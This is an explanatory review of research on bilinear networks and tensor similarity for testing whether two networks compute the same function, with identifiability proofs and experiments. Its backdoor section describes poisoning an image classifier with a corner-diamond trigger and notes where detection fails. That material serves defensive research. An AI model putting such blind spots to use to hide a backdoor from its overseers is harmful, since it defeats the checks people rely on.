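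The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the network would be interpretable. Few buyers would want a network that costs ten times as much if people understood it only slightly better, and Riggs admits that nobody has yet produced a multilinear model that meets his standard. He gives tensor networks a 40% chance of solving interpretability completely, and says the obstacle is conceptual, since researchers lack good definitions of a feature, a circuit or simplicity. Adding constraints to make a model easier to understand could also make it even less efficient. For these reasons he doesn't rank larger training runs among his ten most useful projects, although readers keep suggesting them.

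It is also unclear how many high-stakes jobs are narrow enough for a small model. A network that looks for tumours in one kind of scan may need little general knowledge. Driving, which Riggs mentions as needing high reliability, involves many unusual situations that a small model may not have the capacity to handle.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue more modestly that even if multilinear models never match standard ones, interpretability researchers can use them as test beds, because they can perform nontrivial tasks and still allow algebraic analysis. For example, a researcher could try out a definition of a "circuit" on a multilinear model, where exact calculation can show whether it works, before applying it to an ordinary model. This is useful only if the lessons carry over to ordinary models. That seems more likely for bilinear layers, which differ from SwiGLU by a single function,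 than for bilinear attention, whose weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

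## Testing whether two networks compute the same function

Researchers often need to compare two networks, such as a model before and after extra training, or a model and a simplified version meant to explain it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues require a measure of similarity to depend only on the models and not on a dataset, to stay the same when changes to the weights don't change the function, and to be efficient enough to compute for large networks.

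The usual measures are unreliable tests of whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing outputs on a dataset misses any difference that appears only on other inputs, and comparing weights one by one can make two networks look unrelated even when they compute the same function.

Comparing hidden activations is an unreliable way to test whether two networks compute the same function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal set of weights for a linear network with one hidden layer. They found that networks computing the same function can have almost any hidden activations, and illustrated this by choosing weights that made the activations trace the shape of an elephant. Networks with the same activations can also compute different functions. The activations had to reflect the task only when the network also had to withstand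 noise in its weights. Simulations with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern.

### Weight changes that leave the function alone

A hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes (l·x)(r·x), and its column d of D sets how much of that product goes to each output. The following changes have no effect on what the network computes:

- swapping l and r in any unit
- reordering the units, as long as the rows of L and R and the columns of D move together
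- multiplying l by a and r by b, and dividing d by ab
- replacing D in one layer by MD, and L and R in the next layer by LM⁻¹ and RM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M

Swapping a hidden unit's two input weight vectors, L and R, doesn't change what the unit computes, so swaps alone give a layer with 256 hidden units up to 2²⁵⁶ equivalent versions. Even one swap can make a direct comparison of weights misleading. A unit with L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and output weight D = 1 computes x₁x₂, and so does the same unit with L and R swapped. Yet the cosine similarity between their full weight lists, (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 1), is only 1/3.

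Residual connections rule out the change of basis between two layers, because each layer adds its output to a vector that already has its own coordinates. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) studies networks in which each layer applies a polynomial to Wx and adds the result to x. If the polynomial is a square and there are no biases, the function of almost every such network determines its weights up to the sign of each row of W. The signs can't be determined because (−z)² = z². Three layers of width 4 have 12 rows, so exactly 2¹² = 4,096 sets of weights compute the same function. For almost all polynomials of degree five or more, only one set of weights does.

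In Dahlgren and colleagues' networks, each hidden unit adds directly to one coordinate of x, so the units can't be reordered without changing the function. A residual bilinear layer allows more changes to its weights. Its hidden units reach the output through the matrix D, so they can be reordered or rescaled without changing the function, as long as D is adjusted to compensate.

### One polynomial, one symmetric tensor

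Different weights can compute the same function, so comparing two networks requires a description that is the same for all such weights. For a network written as a single tensor, the symmetric part of the tensor provides this description. As shown earlier, two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts agree. The same is true at every degree, because each polynomial whose terms all have degree n corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor with n input indices. Mathematicians call this correspondence polarisation.

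To get from the polynomial to the tensor, divide each coefficient equally among the possible orders of its factors. The term x₁²x₂ has three orders, so

A₁₁₂ = A₁₂₁ = A₂₁₁ = 1/3

To get back, contract the tensor with n copies of x. The tensor's entries can also come from the values of the function f, without any knowledge of the weights. For degree two, the symmetric interaction matrix Q satisfies

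uᵀQv = ¼[f(u + v) − f(u − v)]

For f = x₁x₂, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), this gives ¼[1 − (−1)] = ½, which is the off-diagonal entry of Q. The same method covers terms of lower degree, because they can be multiplied by the constant 1 in the lifted input until they have the full number of factors.

### When the function determines the weights

The function always determines the symmetric tensor, but it may leave D, L and R open. For example,

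x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

and no amount of swapping, reordering or rescaling turns the two hidden units on the left into the two on the right. Researchers call a network identifiable if its function allows no alternatives beyond the harmless changes. This matters for interpretability because, in a network that isn't identifiable, an explanation based on hidden units describes only one of several equally correct ways to divide up the computation.

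Kruskal's theorem of 1977, whose condition came up earlier in connection with the CP decomposition, guarantees uniqueness for many tensors with three indices. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, contrasts this with matrices, which always have several decompositions once their rank is two or more. His proof starts from a case in which several matrices share the same hidden vectors, as in the earlier example with the outputs (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)² and (f₁·x)² − (f₂·x)². If F is the matrix with columns f₁ and f₂, the interaction matrices are

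Q₁ = FFᵀ and Q₂ = F diag(1, −1) Fᵀ

Multiplying Q₂ by the inverse of Q₁ gives

Q₂Q₁⁻¹ = F diag(1, −1) F⁻¹

whose eigenvectors are f₁ and f₂, although these are not at right angles.

However, Kruskal's condition fails for a symmetrised bilinear layer unless every hidden unit computes a square. Symmetrising splits any other unit into two terms, one with l before r and one with r before l, and both have the same output vector d. These identical vectors are linearly dependent, so k for the output index is 1. With R terms, the other two k's are at most R each, so the three sum to at most 2R + 1, while the condition requires at least 2R + 2.

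The remedy is to keep the two halves of each unit together. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, study sums whose terms each consist of an output vector and a low-rank matrix. A bilinear unit is the case of rank two. They restate an earlier theorem that looks like Kruskal's but counts pairs (l, r) in place of single input vectors, and that also requires the output vectors to be linearly independent. With 768 inputs, at most 384 pairs can be independent. For a layer with 768 outputs and R hidden units, the condition becomes

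R + 384 + 384 ≥ 2R + 2

so it can hold for up to 766 hidden units, and with random weights it does hold with probability 1. The function of such a layer then determines every unit, apart from swaps, order and scale. The layer that Shazeer trained has 2,048 hidden units, too many for this theorem. Its function may still determine its weights, since 227 million coefficients constrain only 4.7 million weights, but the proof would have to come from elsewhere.

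*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies deep networks that raise every hidden value to a fixed power. It proves that if each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable, under a somewhat stricter condition on the number of inputs, then for almost every choice of weights, only finitely many essentially different choices compute the same function. Squaring is enough if the layers never get wider from input to output and the network has at least two outputs. Wider layers may need higher powers, but the power 2d − 1 always suffices for a layer of d units.

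If a layer squares too many weighted sums of its inputs, its weights can't be identified from the function it computes. Four inputs have only ten distinct products of two factors, so when a layer squares more than ten weighted sums of them, infinitely many other choices of weights give the same function. Identification theorems for almost all weights of squaring layers also don't transfer directly to bilinear layers, because they may not cover the special weights needed to represent a bilinear layer with squares. For example, squaring units can compute x₁x₂ only as a difference of squares, which requires two units with exactly opposite output weights.

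Usevich and colleagues give an example of an exception. The pair of outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)²

comes from a network that first computes x₁² and x₂², then squares their sum and their difference. It also comes from a network that first computes x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares both, and obtains the second output by subtraction:

(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)²

Reordering and rescaling can't turn one network into the other, even though each pair of neighbouring layers is unique when taken separately.

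Much remains open for more general activation functions. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) determine when different weights give the same function for polynomial networks with one hidden layer, and for deep ones whose activation degrees grow from layer to layer. Their full answer for deep networks depends on an unproved conjecture. They describe identifiability for ReLU networks as a challenging problem with only partial results.

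### Tensor similarity

Tensor similarity avoids the search for the right hidden units by comparing the symmetric tensors. It treats each tensor as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. In general form, the measure is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, MB⟩ / √(⟨A, MA⟩ ⟨B, MB⟩)

where M is a rule that sets how much each part of a tensor counts. The plain version symmetrises both tensors and then weights all entries equally. For the two units above whose weights had a cosine of 1/3, the symmetrised matrices are identical, so their tensor similarity is 1.

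A tensor similarity of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 means that it is a negative multiple. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which two lists have a cosine of 1 only if they point in the same direction. But proportional functions are not always interchangeable. If a classifier gives two classes the scores 1 and 0, it assigns the first a probability of 73%. Doubling both scores raises that to 88%, even though the tensor similarity between the two versions is 1.

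Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer a Gaussian version, which uses the average of the product of the two outputs over random inputs. Each input entry is an independent standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1. For two bilinear layers with one output each and symmetric interaction matrices A and B, the average is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = Σᵢⱼₖₗ Aᵢⱼ Bₖₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ]

Isserlis' theorem gives the averages on the right. It pairs up the four factors in every possible way and counts 1 for each pairing in which both pairs have matching indices. There are three pairings:

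- i with j and k with l, which leaves (Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ)(Σₖ Bₖₖ) = tr A · tr B
- i with k and j with l, which leaves Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ = tr(AB)
- i with l and j with k, which leaves Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBⱼᵢ = tr(AB)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the last two results are equal because A and B are symmetric. Altogether,

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(AB) + tr A · tr B

The trace terms can change the score substantially. For x₁² and x₂², the only nonzero entry of A is a 1 in the first diagonal position, and the only nonzero entry of B is a 1 in the second. The plain inner product is tr(AB) = 0, so the plain similarity is 0. The Gaussian inner product is 2 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1, and each function's Gaussian inner product with itself is 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3, so the Gaussian similarity is 1/3. The Gaussian similarity is positive because both functions average 1 over Gaussian inputs, even though they depend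 on different coordinates.

The number of pairings grows with degree. Two polynomials of degree four have eight factors in total, which can be paired in 105 ways. In 24 of these, every pair joins factors from different polynomials. Another 72 have one pair within each polynomial and two pairs across, and the remaining 9 have only pairs within a polynomial. Isserlis' theorem covers only random entries, so the constant 1 in a lifted input must be handled separately.

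For networks written as a single tensor, the plain and Gaussian versions give a score of 1 to exactly the same pairs of functions, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the Gaussian version a stricter equivalence relation. The two versions differ only in how they score functions that are not proportional, as in the example, where the scores are 0 and 1/3.

### Forgetting a digit

In each of four experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and compared every pair.

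They first trained a classifier with one bilinear layer of 256 hidden units on about 73,000 greyscale images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Training began with the digits 0 to 4, and later stages added one digit at a time until all ten were present. They then ran a control stage with the same ten digits, removed the 9s for the next stage, and restored them for the last. Each stage lasted 20 passes through the data and ended with validation accuracy between 83% and 85%.

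Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9s from those without them. Cosine similarity between the raw weights (matrix cosine) and a standard comparison of the outputs both showed this separation much less clearly. The separation was sharper for a slice, the part of the tensor that belongs to one output. After the 9s were removed, the slice for digit 9 resembled the slices from before the network had seen a 9 and was nearly perpendicular to those from the stages with 9s.

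The team also checked whether this held across separately trained networks. They trained a second network from a different random starting point, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten, and subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when the 9s were removed from its training data and recovered when they were put back. Comparing weights directly would work poorly here, because separately trained networks arrange their hidden units differently. However, removing a whole class is a large change, because the network can then lower its score for 9 on every image without penalty.

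### Modular addition

In the next experiment, a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units learned to add two numbers modulo 113. It trained for 100,000 steps on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks on this task often show "grokking", which means they memorise the training examples early and only much later start to get new ones right. They solve new examples by representing the numbers as waves of certain frequencies, an algorithm that earlier researchers had worked out in detail.

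This network got the training examples right almost at once, and its validation accuracy later jumped from chance to perfect. The similarity scores fell into three blocks, for the random starting weights, the memorising network and the final solution. They also showed that the network kept changing after the jump in accuracy, which agrees with the fact that its frequencies settled only near the end of training. The loss kept falling until about the same time, so the loss curve alone would also have shown that training was not finished, but not that the network was reorganising its frequencies.

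### A hidden trigger

The backdoor experiment is the closest to a safety application. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued training an SVHN classifier after adding a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network then labelled 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on ordinary images was still 85% in training and 81% in testing.

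To measure how clearly each method separated the checkpoints before and after the attack, the team took the average similarity within the two groups and subtracted the average similarity between them:

| What is compared | Split score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights (matrix cosine) | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

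The test in the last row gives the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger could run it. Of the other methods, tensor similarity did best. In a post about the work, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that matrix cosine was "not a bad baseline" here, and that choosing the slice for 9 in advance would be cheating, since a defender wouldn't know the target. But with ten classes, a defender could inspect all ten slices. The slice for 4 also changed, which the researchers attribute to the resemblance between a 4 and a 9.

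In practice, a defender would face two further problems. The comparison requires a clean earlier checkpoint, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. The score also can't distinguish an attack from legitimate retraining. In the forgetting experiment, adding a new digit produced a clear split too.

### A small language model

The last experiment used the two-layer, attention-only language model described earlier, with bilinear attention and about 2.9 million parameters. Training on roughly 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, took five hours on one graphics card. The team compared 101 checkpoints, spaced closely at the start of training and further apart later.

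The other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several blocks with sharp boundaries. The model's ability to predict common short token sequences was also changing during most of this period. This suggests that at least some of the boundaries reflect real learning, but the team did not investigate what changed at any of them.

One of the measures that missed these blocks compared the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs. This is puzzling because, by the derivation above, such a comparison should closely track Gaussian tensor similarity. The disagreement might come from the scale of the inputs, the final normalisation, or the way the method handles several layers.

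### Where the guarantee fails for deep networks

The guarantee that proportional functions score 1 depends on averaging over all orders of the input indices, but the Gram recursion averages only within each layer. A worked check, not from the paper, shows the effect on the score.

Give two networks the same first layer, with outputs y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂² and y₃ = x₁x₂. The second layer computes y₁y₂ in one network and y₃² in the other, so both networks compute x₁²x₂². The symmetric matrices for y₁ and y₂ have entries only on the diagonal, and the one for y₃ has entries only off it, so ⟨y₁, y₃⟩ = ⟨y₂, y₃⟩ = 0. The inner product between the networks is then

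½[⟨y₁, y₃⟩⟨y₂, y₃⟩ + ⟨y₁, y₃⟩⟨y₂, y₃⟩] = 0

The tensors have squared norms of ½ and ¼ and a similarity of 0, even though they represent the same function. With full symmetrisation, both would have the same six entries of 1/6, and their similarity would be 1.

Averaging over only the input orders that preserve the layers' grouping can fail to show that two networks compute the same function. A two-layer network has four input places, which the first layer joins in pairs. Four places have 24 possible orders, but only 8 keep the pairs together. Averaging over those 8 never turns (x₁x₁)(x₂x₂) into (x₁x₂)(x₁x₂), although both equal x₁²x₂². A three-layer network has eight input places, and the averaging covers 128 of their 40,320 orders.

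The same problem occurs in the example from Usevich and colleagues. Their two networks compute identical outputs, but the plain similarity between them, calculated layer by layer, is 4/√(8 · 12), or about 0.41.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state in an appendix that they use only the symmetries compatible with the tree of layers. They present the result as a sound way to compare models with the same tree structure. The two networks in the check have the same structure, and even the same first layer, so this condition doesn't exclude them. Elsewhere, they claim that the measure captures global functional equivalence, and they require that spreading a mechanism across several layers not affect the score. For deep networks, the layer-by-layer calculation doesn't meet that requirement.

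If two deep networks have a similarity score of exactly 1, their functions are proportional, but a lower score doesn't prove that the functions differ. Comparing the outputs of two polynomial networks on a single random input can settle whether they compute the same function, just as a random input can settle whether one network always outputs zero. This test doesn't measure how similar two different networks are. Estimating that from random samples is slow, because halving the error takes four times as many samples.

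Three of the four experiments used a single bilinear layer, so this problem doesn't affect them. The attention model's checkpoints all came from the same training run and probably divided the computation between the layers in similar ways. Still, some of the boundaries could be points where computation moved from one layer to the other while the function stayed nearly the same.

### Inputs that look like noise

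Real inputs are very different from independent Gaussian numbers. An image made of such numbers looks like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal. Gaussian similarity therefore compares two image classifiers mainly on inputs that neither is likely to receive.

A commenter on the post by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues made this objection about language models, where most of the measured difference might come from behaviour on random strings. The reply was that sensitivity to random strings is "a feature (not a bug)", and that anyone who disagrees can choose a different M, for example one based on the covariance of a dataset. If the inputs have covariance matrix C, the formula becomes

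E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(ACBC) + tr(AC) · tr(BC)

This makes the similarity score depend on the data again, so it can again miss some differences between networks. Suppose a network that computed x₁² changes to x₁² + x₂². With standard normal inputs, the similarity between the two versions is 0.82. If x₂ has a variance of only 0.01 in the dataset, the similarity rises above 0.9999. Similarly, a backdoor that uses a normally constant corner of the image could have almost no effect on the score.

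The team also tested how much the Gaussian assumption matters. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, with five runs for each of nine input distributions, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs on the actual data. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including some that were far from Gaussian and one with correlated inputs. It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. In that case, the networks learned never to choose the fourth position, so many of their weights had little effect on the outputs but still contributed to the tensor.

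This evidence is limited because the networks have only four inputs, far fewer than an image has. The case with poor results is also the one most like real images, whose border pixels are often nearly constant. Most of the networks also never learned the task properly, because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, while changing all the signs turns the second-highest number into the second-lowest. Accuracy stalled at around 50% or lower on the six distributions that are symmetric around zero, so most of the high correlations come from networks that were wrong about half the time or more.

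### From detecting a change to explaining it

A similarity score is a single number and a slice narrows a change down to one output, but neither shows what the network now does differently. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that their experiments demonstrate detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to particular components. In the backdoor experiment, a researcher could not tell from the score that the backdoor involved a black diamond in the upper right corner.

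The difference between two bilinear layers is itself a bilinear layer, so a researcher could look for the trigger by subtracting the old interaction matrix for digit 9 from the new one and drawing the leading eigenvectors as images. A patch in the corner of one of these images would identify the trigger from the weights alone. The team does not report trying this. The result might be hard to read, because continued training also changes many weights unrelated to the trigger, and eigenvectors can blend features that are not at right angles.

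In the comments under the post, the same person who answered the objection about random strings admitted having "really struggled" to find a decomposition whose parts have clear meanings. The suggestion there was to group everything that writes to the same output direction into one term, without penalizing a complicated interaction matrix. Domanov and De Lathauwer study this kind of decomposition, and their theorems can guarantee in some cases that the terms are unique, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether a person can understand them.
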